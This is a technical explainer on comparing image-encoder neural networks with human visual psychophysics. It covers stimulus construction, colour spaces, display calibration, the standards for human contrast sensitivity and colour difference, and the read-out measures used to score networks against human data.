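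Noise images can contain somewhat higher frequencies because the limit applies separately to the horizontal and vertical directions. Diagonal stripes on the same grid can reach 42 cpd, so noise at 32 cpd is possible, but it contains only oblique orientations.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues use 64 pixels per degree, which raises the sampling limit to 32 cpd, the highest frequency they test. A frequency exactly at this limit is still unsafe, because the strength of the sampled pattern depends on where the pixels fall on the wave. Images at 60 or 64 pixels per degree also cannot test the finest patterns that people see, since a limit of human vision of 94 pixels per degree corresponds to 47 cpd.

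### Gabor patches and noise

Cai and colleagues define a black-and-white Gabor patch as

G(x, y) = L_b [1 + c · sin(2πρx/p) · exp(−(x² + y²)/(2p²R²))].

Here L_b is the background luminance, c the contrast, ρ the spatial frequency in cpd and p the number of pixels per degree. The position (x, y) is in pixels from the centre. The sine produces the stripes and the exponential fades them out. The patch radius R is the distance in degrees at which the exponential has dropped to 61%, so the visible patch extends beyond R.

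A patch with a radius of 1 degree still has a fading factor of 17% at the middle of each edge of a 224-pixel image, so the image border cuts it off before it has fully faded. The human prediction from castleCSF is for a complete patch. The loss is modest, but an experimenter could avoid it with a smaller radius or a larger image.

Human studies also differ in the shape of their patches, so Ashraf and colleagues had to convert them to a common form for castleCSF. They treat a disc as a Gabor patch whose radius R is half the disc's diameter, and a rectangle as a disc of equal area. Because these equivalences are approximate, they let each dataset's sensitivity shift slightly in the fit.

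To test patch size, Cai and colleagues vary R from 0.1 to 1 degree and use a grating of 8 cycles per degree. At 60 pixels per degree, one cycle takes 7.5 pixels. A coarser grating would not show a complete cycle inside the smallest patches.

Band-limited noise is a random texture whose spatial frequencies lie in a chosen range. The recipe has five steps:

1. Draw an independent random value for each pixel from a normal distribution.
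2. Apply a Fourier transform, which breaks the texture down into gratings.
3. Set the strength of all gratings outside the chosen range to zero.
4. Transform back to an image and divide by its standard deviation.
5. Multiply by the desired contrast, add 1 and multiply by the background luminance.

In a 224-pixel image at 60 pixels per degree, the gratings from step 2 are 0.27 cpd apart along each axis, so a narrow band around 0.5 cpd contains only a few of them. Two random samples can therefore look quite different, which is why Hernández-Cámara and colleagues made 25 independent samples for each combination of frequency and contrast.

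The contrast of noise made this way is its standard deviation divided by its mean. A grating's contrast is instead the height of its wave above the mean, divided by the mean, so a grating with a contrast of 0.1 has a standard deviation of only 0.071 of the mean. An experimenter who compares the two kinds of stimulus has to convert one of the measures, or patterns of equal strength will seem to show a difference in sensitivity.

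Cai and colleagues use noise masks with contrasts of up to 0.5. At the highest contrast, about 2% of the pixels lie more than two standard deviations below the mean and would need a negative luminance, so the display model has to set them to black. Rounding distorts weak noise. With 8-bit levels and a mean of 100 cd/m², noise of 0.5% contrast moves only about one pixel in nine to a neighbouring level, which leaves a scatter of dots that no longer has the intended range of frequencies.

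Physical units also let an experimenter repeat the conditions of a particular human experiment. For masking by a grating, Cai and colleagues place a 2 cpd Gabor patch on a 2 cpd grating at 32 cd/m², the luminance used in a 1994 study of human masking. For masking by noise, they use 37 cd/m² to match a 1992 study. The masking images in *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* have a mean luminance of 50 cd/m² and show patches of 4 cpd noise on backgrounds of 4 cpd noise. The contrasts start at zero and rise in equal steps, so that the user can also judge the effect by eye.

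### Colour

A coloured grating changes hue and may keep luminance constant. To design one, the experimenter works in terms of the L, M and S cones. Ashraf and colleagues calculate the response of each cone type from the spectrum of light that the screen emits, weighted by the cone's sensitivity at each wavelength. They write L₀, M₀ and S₀ for the responses to the background and ΔL, ΔM and ΔS for the changes that the pattern causes. The signals in the three opponent channels are then:

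- achromatic: ΔL + ΔM
- red-green: ΔL − 2.3112 ΔM
- yellow-violet: −ΔL − ΔM + 50.9875 ΔS

With these constants, a neutral grey produces no red-green or yellow-violet signal. Vision scientists call this colour space DKL, after Derrington, Krauskopf and Lennie.

To make a pattern for one channel, the experimenter sets the other two signals to zero and solves for the cone changes. In a pure red-green pattern, the L and M responses change by equal and opposite amounts and the S response stays constant (ΔM = −ΔL, ΔS = 0). A pure yellow-violet pattern changes only the S response. The Gabor formula then sets the size of the change at each pixel.

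Ashraf and colleagues measure the strength of any coloured pattern by its cone contrast,

C = √{[(ΔL/L₀)² + (ΔM/M₀)² + (ΔS/S₀)²]/3}.

For a black-and-white pattern, all three ratios are the same, and C equals the ordinary contrast.

Next, the experimenter converts the cone responses at each pixel into amounts of red, green and blue light. Each primary colour of the screen excites the three cone types in fixed proportions, so solving three linear equations gives these amounts. Some may be negative or above the screen's maximum, and the screen cannot produce them. The experimenter therefore checks that every pixel lies within the screen's gamut, the range of colours it can show, before applying the sRGB curve.

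On the assumed display, a grey of 100 cd/m² uses a quarter of the peak of each primary. The green half of a red-green grating needs less red light than the grey, and the check fails once red reaches zero. Red supplies about 21% of the luminance of white and green about 72%, so green only has to rise from 0.25 to about 0.32 of its peak to replace the luminance of all the red in the grey. Removing all the red changes the L and M responses by less than a fifth each, because both cone types respond to both primaries. The red-green contrasts in the tests of Cai and colleagues therefore stop at 0.12, while the black-and-white ones go up to 1.

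Many coloured stimuli are plain patches instead of gratings. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) compared how encoders and people separate similar colours, using patches defined in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances are roughly equal perceived differences. CIELAB describes a colour by its lightness, its position from green to red (a*) and its position from blue to yellow (b*). A colour's distance from grey is called its chroma.

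Ehab and colleagues tested chroma values of 5, 20, 60 and 80 and converted the patches to sRGB. Some high-chroma colours fall outside the sRGB gamut. For example, a bluish green with a lightness of 50, an a* of −60 and a b* of 0 has a chroma of 60 and would need a red value of −0.10. If the conversion replaces negative values with zero, the patch that reaches the network has a chroma of about 39 and is slightly lighter. The experimenter would then be comparing the model's response to this patch with human thresholds for the intended colour.

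CIELAB also describes colours relative to a white. Ehab and colleagues give the constant luminance of their patches as 50 cd/m². If this refers to a CIELAB lightness of 50, the patch has 18.4% of the luminance of white, and would be at 50 cd/m² only on a screen whose white is about 271 cd/m². On the 400 cd/m² display it would be at 74 cd/m². The distinction does not change the pixel values, but it affects which human data are comparable.

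Some classic colour experiments use light of a single wavelength, which no screen can produce. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* instead uses bands of wavelengths 5 nanometres wide, and adds a weak light containing all wavelengths to dilute the colour enough to bring it within the range of digital values.

### An observer with no eye

For a network, the experimenter has to assume a peak luminance and a number of pixels per degree, and the same pixel values are compatible with different assumptions. Grey level 137 represents 100 cd/m² if the peak is 400 cd/m², and 25 cd/m² if the peak is 100 cd/m². People's contrast sensitivity differs between these two luminances, so the assumed peak determines which human sensitivity curve the model has to match.

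Suppose an encoder responds most strongly to stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. At an assumed 60 pixels per degree, its response peaks at 3 cpd, within the human range of 2 to 4 that Cai and colleagues give. At 30 pixels per degree the peak is at 1.5 cpd, and at 120 it is at 6 cpd. Changing the assumed value shifts the whole curve along a logarithmic frequency axis without changing its shape. A peak in the human range is therefore weak evidence that the encoder matches human vision, especially if the experimenter chose the value after seeing the curve. The width of the curve on that axis is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the assumed value.

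Changing the assumed number of pixels per degree also changes the size of the patch in degrees. A Gabor patch with a radius of 60 pixels has a radius of 1 degree at 60 pixels per degree and 2 degrees at 30. People are more sensitive to coarse gratings when the patch is larger, so the human curve has to be recalculated too. The values used so far are similar. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* uses 64 pixels per degree, with images 128 pixels and 2 degrees wide. The difference between 60 and 64 moves a curve by only 7%.

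Preprocessing software often alters the image further before it reaches the network. Ehab and colleagues resize and normalise their patches with the standard procedure for each encoder. Resizing doesn't change a uniform patch, but it can greatly alter a grating. If the software shrinks an image 256 pixels wide at 64 pixels per degree to 224 pixels, the image still covers 4 degrees but has only 56 pixels per degree, so it can carry no more than 28 cpd. Finer stripes either blur into grey or turn into coarser ones, depending on the resizing method. Enlarging an image keeps the stripes but usually softens the finest ones.

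Normalisation subtracts one constant from each colour channel and divides the result by another. These constants are usually the channel's mean and standard deviation in the training photographs. With the widely used ImageNet constants, the grey value of 0.537 becomes 0.23 for red, 0.36 for green and 0.58 for blue. No information is lost, but a neutral grey no longer has the same value in all three channels. Leaving out this step, or using the constants of a different model, gives the network a tinted image with a different contrast.

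Many current encoders are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process each one as a unit. In some versions of DINOv2 these squares are 14 pixels wide, or 0.23 degrees at 60 pixels per degree. One cycle of a 4.29 cpd grating fills each square, so every square contains the same stripes, apart from the fading of the Gabor patch. At nearby frequencies the stripes shift from one square to the next. The grid may therefore raise or lower an encoder's response at certain frequencies. This effect should change when the experimenter moves the pattern by a few pixels or uses an encoder with squares of a different size, whereas a general preference for a spatial frequency should remain.

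Image compression can also alter a stimulus, especially when a model receives files over the internet. JPEG discards fine detail and weak variations that people are unlikely to notice, which include many of the patterns in a threshold test. It also commonly stores colour at half the resolution of brightness. At 60 pixels per degree this leaves 30 for colour, so a red-green grating above 15 cpd cannot be reproduced. Ashraf and colleagues doubt that even people miss this loss of colour detail, since the average resolution limit they measured was 89 pixels per degree for red-green patterns, almost as high as for black and white, and 53 for yellow-violet patterns. A lossless format such as PNG avoids the problem, provided the service does not compress the image again.

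Calculation cannot remove every difference between people and networks. In a human experiment, the observer sees the pattern for a set time after adapting to the background. A network that processes each image separately has no equivalent of viewing time or adaptation. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) advise researchers to state such differences and allow for them in the design and analysis. In one of their case studies, a difference between people and machines in recognising objects disappeared when they made the experimental conditions more alike.

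### Calibrating a real screen

For human observers, the experimenter calibrates the display by measuring the light it emits. A photometer records the luminance of a uniform patch at a series of pixel values. The experimenter fits a gamma curve and inverts it to make a table of the pixel value needed for each luminance. For coloured stimuli, an instrument that measures spectra records each primary separately, and those spectra determine the cone responses. A chin rest keeps the eye at a known distance, so the number of pixels per degree can be calculated from the pixel spacing.

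Screens change with age and temperature, so laboratories repeat the measurements. Several older studies behind castleCSF did not report the screen's spectrum, so Ashraf and colleagues had to assume one typical of the display type, such as a cathode-ray tube.

If a laboratory reports that a screen emitted 100 cd/m² when it emitted 80, another measurement can reveal the error. The peak luminance assumed for a network, say 400 cd/m², can't be checked by measurement, so an experimenter can only state the value, fix it before the test and check whether the conclusions hold with a different one.

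An experimenter can also change spatial frequency on a real screen by moving the screen instead of resizing the image. Resizing alters an image's frequency content, except at whole-number ratios. To avoid this, Ashraf and colleagues mounted a display on motorised rails and moved it towards or away from the observer, which changed the number of pixels per degree without changing the image. For a network, the only equivalent of moving the screen away is a smaller image, which requires resizing.

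### Software

Psychtoolbox, which runs in MATLAB or Octave, and PsychoPy, which runs in Python, are free packages common in laboratories that test people. Both can draw gratings and noise, apply a measured gamma table and control the timing of a trial. PsychoPy also stores the screen's width and viewing distance, so the experimenter can specify sizes in degrees of visual angle.

Tests of networks need no screen and can use simpler tools. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* provides the MATLAB scripts that generate its stimuli. The scripts use Colorlab, a toolbox that converts between physical descriptions of colour and digital values, and Vistalab, which generates spatial patterns. Colorlab is calibrated here for a standard computer screen, so the images are only approximately correct on other screens. Users can change the luminance, frequency, orientation and contrast of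 the patterns to generate a new series.

Cai and colleagues have released the code for their nine tests together with detailed results for each model. The code for castleCSF is also public. It takes the same inputs as the stimulus recipes, such as luminance, colour direction, size and frequency, so the same settings can generate both the image and the human value for comparison.

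## Which facts about human vision are standardised enough to compare numerically?

The castleCSF code returns human sensitivity to almost any grating a tester can generate. No comparable formula covers a grating on a background of tilted stripes, where a tester knows only that the grating gets harder to see as the stripes become parallel to it. Other effects fall between these two cases because experimenters measured them precisely but for only a few stimuli.

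The human data therefore fall into three grades. Standards, which are either adopted by an official body or based on one formula that researchers fitted to many measurements, give a value for any stimulus within a stated range. Single experiments give values that hold only for the stimuli and viewing conditions they used. Trends give only a direction or the expected order of a set of curves.

### Official and pooled standards

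The oldest standard is the luminous efficiency curve, V(λ), which the CIE adopted in 1924. It gives how strongly light of each wavelength contributes to luminance. The curve peaks at 555 nanometres, a yellowish green, and falls to half its peak at about 510 and 610 nanometres. Photometers weight light by this curve, so every value in cd/m² depends on it.

To test a network against the curve, an experimenter shows it narrow bands of wavelengths and compares its responses with V(λ). But an image file has only three values per pixel. If the network responds roughly linearly to small changes, the test reduces to whether it weights red, green and blue in the same proportions as luminance, about 21%, 72% and 7% on an sRGB screen.

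For differences between colours, the current CIE standard is a formula called CIEDE2000, whose history Ehab and colleagues summarise. In 1942 David MacAdam showed that the colours an observer cannot tell from a given colour form an ellipse on the CIE colour diagram, and that the size and tilt of the ellipse vary from colour to colour. A later dataset, BFD, combined more than 120 ellipses from 13 experiments, and another, RIT-DuPont, measured 875 pairs of colours. Equal distances in CIELAB, the colour space from 1976, still did not match equal perceived differences, so later formulas rescaled them. In outline, CIEDE2000 calculates

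ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R(ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H)].

Here ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, chroma and hue, the S terms rescale them, and R is a correction that matters mainly for blues. S_C is 1 + 0.045C, so it grows with the chroma C. For a yellow with a chroma of 5, a chroma difference of about 1.2 CIELAB units gives a ΔE of 1. At a chroma of 60, a ΔE of 1 takes a chroma difference of 3.7 units but a hue difference of only about 1.6. The region of similar colours is therefore an ellipse whose long axis points towards grey.

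CIEDE2000 summarises judgements of surface colours under industrial viewing conditions. It suits large uniform patches in good light, but not fine coloured patterns or dim scenes. One unit of ΔE is only roughly a just-noticeable difference, so comparing the shape and direction of a model's colour-discrimination ellipses with human ones is safer than comparing their size.

The ModelFest thresholds come from sixteen people who detected 43 small black-and-white patterns at the centre of gaze, at about 30 cd/m². In 2005 Andrew Watson and Albert Ahumada fitted simple models to these thresholds, which led to the Spatial Standard Observer. This model converts an image to contrast, weights each spatial frequency by a contrast sensitivity function and gives less weight to areas away from the point of gaze. It then combines the weighted contrast into one number, scaled so that a pattern at the detection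 threshold scores 1. It accepts any greyscale pattern, whereas castleCSF deals with gratings and discs, but it rests on measurements at a single light level.

castleCSF covers far more conditions. Ashraf and colleagues fitted it to 2,287 measurements, at luminances from 0.002 to 10,000 cd/m². They report errors in decibels, a decibel being 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between two sensitivities. The error of 3.59 decibels is therefore a factor of about 1.5. A neural network that they trained on the same data had an error of 5.8 decibels, nearly a factor of 2, and did not give plausible trends.

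When fitting castleCSF, Ashraf and colleagues let each study's sensitivities shift by a constant factor, except those from one study with 23 observers, which they kept fixed. The shape of castleCSF therefore draws on all 18 studies, but its overall height depends largely on that one. This makes castleCSF more reliable for testing the shapes of a model's sensitivity curves than for testing its absolute sensitivities.

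In castleCSF, colour sensitivity is low-pass, meaning it stays level at low spatial frequencies and falls at higher ones. The frequency at which colour vision fails is less certain. Kathy Mullen's 1985 measurements put it at about 12 cpd for red-green patterns, but castleCSF predicts at least 32 cpd for another dataset. This is probably because people differ in how much their L and M cones contribute to luminance. A red-green grating with constant luminance for the average person has faint light and dark stripes for many individuals, who can detect the stripes instead of the colour. A network that isolated colour perfectly would therefore disagree with castleCSF at high frequencies.

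Comparing the heights of curves for different colours also requires care. In units of cone contrast, some datasets show higher sensitivity to red-green patterns than to black-and-white ones, but Ashraf and colleagues explain that these units have an arbitrary scale for each colour direction. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* proposes computing one correlation across the black-and-white and colour curves, so that the score reflects their relative heights. This works only if the human values and the stimuli use the same units of contrast.

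### Opponent curves that a trivial network reproduces

The opponent colour curves of Jameson and Hurvich, which show how strongly light of each wavelength looks red or green, and yellow or blue, are also less standardised than they appear. The classical data come from just two observers, who used slightly different lights to cancel the colours. One used wavelengths of 467, 490, 588 and 700 nanometres, and the other 475, 500, 580 and 700.

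Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023), in *Psychophysics of Artificial Neural Networks Questions Classical Hue Cancellation Experiments*, found a more serious problem when they simulated the experiment with a network whose output is identical to its input, so it does no colour processing. For each wavelength, a program adjusted the amounts of the four cancelling lights until the mixture matched grey in the network's output. These amounts closely resembled the human curves, whether the input was in cone responses, ordinary RGB values or an opponent colour space.

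The result makes sense because two lights with the same three input values still match after any processing of those values. The amounts needed for a match therefore depend on the receptors and the choice of cancelling lights, not on the network's later processing. When Vila-Tomás and colleagues moved the cancelling lights away from the classical wavelengths, the curves became less and less like the human ones.

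Agreement with these curves in a cancellation test is therefore almost no evidence about how a network processes colour. A better method is to record each channel's signed response to narrow bands of wavelengths, because the result then depends on how the network combines red, green and blue. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* does this for one of its models.

### Values that belong to one experiment

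Cai and colleagues take the human values for six of their nine tests from castleCSF. The other three tests each use a single experiment: John Foley's 1994 experiment for masking by a grating, Karl Gegenfurtner and Daniel Kiper's from 1992 for masking by noise, and Mark Georgeson and Geoffrey Sullivan's from 1975 for matching contrasts.

In the grating experiment, thresholds follow the dipper curve. Legge and Foley measured the slope of its rising part in 1980, using gratings of 2 cycles per degree. For strong masks, the threshold grew approximately as the mask contrast to the power of 0.6, so raising the mask contrast from 5% to 50% raises the threshold about fourfold (10^0.6 ≈ 4).

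The dip occurs only when the light and dark bars of the target line up with those of the mask. With a noise mask, the threshold still rises with mask contrast, but the dip disappears. A tester who looked for the dip with a noise mask, or with a grating shifted by half a cycle, would wrongly conclude that the model lacks a human property.

The exponent of 0.6 also helps to explain why human response to contrast levels off. If a target lines up with its mask, detecting it means noticing an increase in the mask's contrast. Following Fechner, suppose that every just-noticeable increase adds the same amount to the internal response. The slope of the response at contrast c is then proportional to 1/c^0.6, and adding up the steps gives

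response ∝ c^0.4.

A tenfold increase in contrast thus multiplies the response by only about 2.5. This calculation holds only for contrasts well above threshold, and it assumes that the response varies randomly from trial to trial by the same amount at low and high contrast. The curve relating response to contrast is therefore inferred from measured thresholds.

Matching experiments measure the perception of visible patterns more directly. Georgeson and Sullivan showed observers a reference grating of 5 cycles per degree (cpd) at a luminance of 10 cd/m². The observers adjusted the contrast of a second grating, with a different spatial frequency, until the two appeared to have the same contrast. Cai and colleagues reproduce this experiment with eight reference contrasts from 0.5% to 62.9% and test gratings from 0.25 to 25 cpd.

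At low contrast, the matches followed the contrast sensitivity function. Very fine and very coarse gratings needed more contrast than the 5 cpd grating to look equally strong. At high contrast, the matching curves became nearly flat, so gratings of different frequencies looked about equally strong when their physical contrasts were equal. Vision scientists call this contrast constancy. It helps objects keep their appearance at different distances. For example, walking away from a striped shirt raises its spatial frequency but does not make clearly visible stripes look faded.

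Suppose the contrast threshold is 0.5% at 5 cpd and 5% at 20 cpd. Contrast constancy implies that the two gratings look about equally strong when both have 60% contrast. If the CSF applied at all contrasts, the finer grating would always need ten times as much contrast to look as strong as the coarser one. A network whose response to strong gratings follows the human CSF therefore differs from people, even though it might score well against castleCSF.

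The experiment's conditions are hard to reproduce in full. An image 3.7 degrees wide holds less than one cycle (one light and one dark bar) of the lowest-frequency grating, 0.25 cpd. Constancy is also only partial across luminance, with clear departures in dim light, where vision depends on the rods, so the flat curves at 10 cd/m² are not a reference for every brightness.

### Known mainly as trends

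On a background of 1 cd/m², equal steps in the luminance of a grey patch look larger at the dark end than at the light end. Lighter backgrounds lower the curve of brightness against luminance, shift it towards higher luminances and give it an S shape. The curve is steepest where the patch and background have similar luminances, and Paul Whittle called this steepening the crispening effect.

Published brightness measurements are too sparse to cover every test image, but a tester could get approximate numbers from CIECAM16, a colour appearance model that the CIE recommends. Its lightness value depends partly on the ratio between the luminance of the background and that of white. All else equal, a patch that produces half the response of white has a lightness of about 40 on a background at 20% of white, and about 32 at 80%. CIECAM16 correctly predicts that the patch looks lighter on the darker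 background, but it doesn't model crispening, the steeper change in perceived lightness when a patch's luminance is close to the background's. A human reference curve taken from it would therefore be smooth where measured human curves have a steep section.

Colour adaptation shows similar trends. On a grey background, the same step in redness or greenness looks larger near grey than among strong colours. On a reddish background, a patch must be slightly reddish to look grey, and the more saturated the background, the redder the patch must be. The curves of perceived colour are therefore S-shaped and cross zero at different points for different backgrounds. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* illustrates this with patches that deviate from white in equal steps along its red-green and yellow-blue axes.

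Researchers have carefully measured masking between different patterns, but only for particular stimuli. In Legge and Foley's experiment with wide gratings, the effect of a strong mask on a 2 cpd target fell to half when the mask was about three quarters of an octave lower (1.2 cpd) or one octave (a doubling of frequency) higher (4 cpd). Wilson, McFarlane and Phillips (1983) used masking to estimate how narrowly the channels are tuned, partly because masks can raise thresholds by a factor of 5 to 10, which is easy to measure. These values do not transfer directly to noise patches on noise backgrounds, but masking there still generally grows as the mask and target become more alike.

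### The ten properties of the low-level test

*A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* includes facts of all three grades. Its ten properties describe what early vision keeps and discards between the retina and the first visual area of the cortex, V1, and they produce effects that a tester can check by eye. An extension to 20 properties is under way with Bowers. The table summarises the list.

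| No. | Property | Stimuli | What people do | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spectral sensitivity | Narrow bands of wavelengths | Sensitivity to luminance peaks in the green; opponent responses change sign along the spectrum | Values |
| 2 | Brightness and colour response | Grey and coloured patches on various backgrounds | Responses level off, and the background shifts the curves | Order; values without adaptation |
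| 3 | Black-and-white contrast sensitivity | Gabor patches or noise | Sensitivity peaks at medium frequencies | Values |
| 4 | Colour contrast sensitivity | Coloured Gabor patches or noise | Sensitivity is level at low frequencies, then falls | Values |
| 5 | Receptive fields | Single points of light, or noise | Cells respond to spots with a contrasting surround, or to stripes of one orientation and size | Disputed |
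| 6 | Contrast response | Patterns of rising contrast | The response rises quickly, then levels off | Values |
| 7 | Contrast response by frequency | The same at several frequencies | The response is strongest at medium frequencies, or at low ones for colour | Values in most lists |
| 8 | Masking by contrast | Patterns on similar backgrounds | Stronger backgrounds hide the pattern more | Order; values without a mask |
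| 9 | Masking by frequency | Patterns on finer or coarser backgrounds | Similar frequencies mask most | Order; values without a mask |
| 10 | Masking by orientation | Patterns on tilted backgrounds | Parallel backgrounds mask most | Order; values without a mask |

The last column is a simplification, because the paper contradicts itself about which properties suit strict comparison. When it introduces its examples, it lists properties 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7. In its method, it applies the Pearson correlation to properties 1 and 3 to 7, and to the curves without adaptation or masks in the others, and estimates that these make up about 70% of the tests. A few paragraphs later, it treats property 5 as not standardised. A summary of the results lists only 1, 3, 4 and 6, while the closing remarks add 5 and place 7 in the group with qualitative trends.

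Properties 1, 3, 4 and 6 are on every list. But the opponent curves in property 1 have the problem described above, and the human curve for property 6 depends on how the response is inferred from thresholds.

Property 5, the receptive field, differs from the rest because it belongs to a single cell. It is the part of the image, and the pattern within it, that changes the cell's activity. Most measurements come from electrodes in animals. Colin Blakemore and Fergus Campbell found indirect evidence in people in 1969, when observers who had adapted to a grating became less sensitive to gratings of similar frequency. The paper suggests repeating this with networks, but warns that the method works only if a network adapts as people do. A tester can also compare the size, frequency and orientation of a network's filters with those of V1 cells. The resulting numbers describe a population of cells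 rather than a human threshold.

Property 7 needs a limit on contrast. In the paper, the expected response is higher for medium frequencies than for fine ones. According to the matching experiments, this difference should shrink as contrast increases, with the curves converging at high contrast. A model could therefore have the right order and still lack contrast constancy.

An earlier version, *A Turing Test for Artificial Nets devoted to model Human Vision* (Vila-Tomás, Li and colleagues, 2025), numbers the list differently, with receptive fields third and the two contrast sensitivity functions fourth and fifth. In both versions, a qualitative judgement of the results on all ten properties was enough to rank the three example networks.

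### How viewing conditions move the curves

Luminance has a large effect on contrast sensitivity. In dim light, sensitivity grows with the square root of the light that reaches the retina, so four times as much light doubles it. In bright light, sensitivity hardly changes with luminance. In castleCSF, the colour channels reach this plateau at about 20 cd/m². Sensitivity to black-and-white patterns starts to fall again above about 1,000 cd/m², especially for coarse patterns. The peak of the black-and-white curve also moves to finer patterns as luminance increases, up to about 500 cd/m². The range of 2 to 4 cpd that Cai and colleagues give for the peak therefore applies at the luminance of ordinary screens, not in moonlight.

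Larger patches are easier to see, up to a limit called the critical area. castleCSF makes sensitivity proportional to

1/√(1 + a_c/a),

where a is the area of the patch and a_c the critical area. A patch at the critical area reaches 71% of the maximum sensitivity, and a patch a quarter of that size reaches 45%. The critical area gets smaller as the pattern gets finer, so enlarging a patch helps coarse patterns most. Some experimenters keep the size of the patch constant, while others keep the number of visible stripes constant, which makes coarse patches larger. The fall in sensitivity at low frequencies is steeper with the first method.

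Viewing time changes the shape of the curve. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which people saw photographs for 200 milliseconds. They argue that at such short viewing times the peak moves to lower frequencies and the curve is almost low-pass. They use this to explain why blurring photographs makes a network's classification errors more like people's.

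Their human data, which D. H. Kelly published in 1979, come from an apparatus that kept the image still on the retina despite eye movements. Ashraf and colleagues left Kelly's data out of castleCSF because they differed too much from measurements with normal viewing. The direction of the shift is well supported, but its exact size for a photograph shown for 200 milliseconds is uncertain. castleCSF has no input for duration, only for the rate at which a pattern flickers, so its values for static patterns are a poor reference for a test with brief glimpses.

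Sensitivity falls with distance from the point of gaze, and it falls faster for fine patterns than for coarse ones. Sensitivity with both eyes is the square root of the sum of the squares of each eye's sensitivity, so two equally good eyes are about 1.4 times as sensitive as one.

Age affects contrast sensitivity mainly through the eye's optics. The lens becomes less transparent, particularly at some wavelengths, and the pupil opens less in dim light. Changes in the nervous system also contribute. castleCSF has no setting for age, so it cannot supply separate curves for a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old.

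### How much people differ

Healthy observers differ considerably even under the same conditions. Ashraf and colleagues report the spread between observers for several of the studies they pooled. The table shows this spread as a standard deviation in decibels and as the equivalent factor in sensitivity.

| Study | Observers | Spread (dB) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelFest, black and white | 16 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
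| Gratings at 0.02 to 10,000 cd/m², black and white | 23 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| The same study, colour | 23 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Discs, black and white | 12 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Discs, colour | 10 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Flickering discs on nine coloured backgrounds | 3 | 6.7 | 2.2 |

If sensitivity is roughly normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with an average of 200 and a spread of 2.8 decibels, about two thirds of people would fall between 145 and 276. Differences between people tend to be larger for colour, partly because of the individual cone differences described above. The figure for the flickering discs comes from only three people, so it is a rough estimate of the spread in the population.

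These figures limit how close a model needs to be to the average observer. The 3.59-decibel error of castleCSF is within the range of differences that Ashraf and colleagues expect between observers. A model that misses the average by 3 decibels is as close to it as a typical person, and one that misses by 1 decibel is closer than most people. A fair test therefore needs the spread between observers as well as the average. For standards published as a single formula, such as V(λ) and CIEDE2000, the tester has to look for the spread in the original studies.

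Averaging can also change the shape of a curve. If one person's sensitivity peaks at 2 cpd and another's at 5 cpd, the average curve is lower and broader than either. A model with a narrow peak might closely match an individual but fit the average badly.

The average also leaves out people with impaired vision. *How the window of visibility varies around polar angle* describes the CSF as a measure of one individual's ability at one location in the visual field, and notes that contrast sensitivity is lower in people with short-sightedness, amblyopia (lazy eye), brain lesions or schizophrenia. A model that matches castleCSF resembles an average of healthy observers, so a designer who uses it to check whether text is legible would miss the difficulties of many readers.

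## How is a response read from a network and scored against human data?

In a human experiment, the observer says yes or presses a key, but an image encoder returns only numbers. A vision transformer that describes each of 256 squares of an image with 768 features, for example, returns 196,608 numbers, and none of them stands for "there is a pattern". The tester therefore has to choose a read-out that turns these numbers into visibility values, and then a score that compares those values with human data.

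### Distance and angle

The simplest read-outs compare the features of an image that contains the pattern with those of a blank image. One is the Euclidean distance, which is calculated by squaring the difference in each feature, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Researchers who use it assume that a pattern is more visible the farther its features are from those of the blank image. The features are not rescaled, so a feature that varies between 0 and 100 has far more influence than one that varies between 0 and 1.

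Cai and colleagues treat each list of features as an arrow that starts at zero, and measure the angle between the two arrows:

S = (1/π) arccos[F_T · F_R / (‖F_T‖ ‖F_R‖)].

F_T and F_R are vectors holding the features of the test image and the blank reference. The dot means multiplying matching features and adding the products, and the bars give a vector's length. S is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect S, so this read-out assumes that only the proportions between features matter.

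Distance and angle can disagree about which of two patterns is more visible. Suppose a network has only two features:

| Image | Features | Distance from blank | Angle from blank | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | (4, 3) | 0 | 0° | 0 |
| Pattern A | (8, 6) | 5 | 0° | 0 |
| Pattern B | (3, 4) | 1.4 | 16.3° | 0.09 |

Pattern A is more than three times as visible as pattern B when visibility is measured by distance. Only B is visible by angle, because A doubles both features, which leaves their proportions unchanged.

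The angle also depends on where zero lies. Adding 10 to both features for every image would leave the distances unchanged, but the angle would become 1.2° for A and 4.2° for B. Which read-out suits a network depends partly on how its later stages use the features. CLIP, for example, matches images with captions by the angle between their final feature lists, so length does not affect the match.

Distance can also be calculated in several ways. The Minkowski distance raises each difference to a power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. It equals the Euclidean distance when p is 2 and the plain sum of the differences when p is 1. The choice of p can change which of two patterns is farther from the blank. If one pattern changes two features by 3 each and another changes a single feature by 5, the first is farther when p is 1 (6 against 5) but nearer when p is 2 (4.2 against 5). Vision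 scientists still debate which exponent best describes how people combine signals.

Cai and colleagues tried several measures, including the plain sum and the Euclidean distance, and chose the angle because its results agreed best with the human data. The agreement they report is probably somewhat too high, since they chose the measure using the same kind of data they tested on. Their negative findings are stronger, because the disagreement remained even under the most favourable measure they tried.

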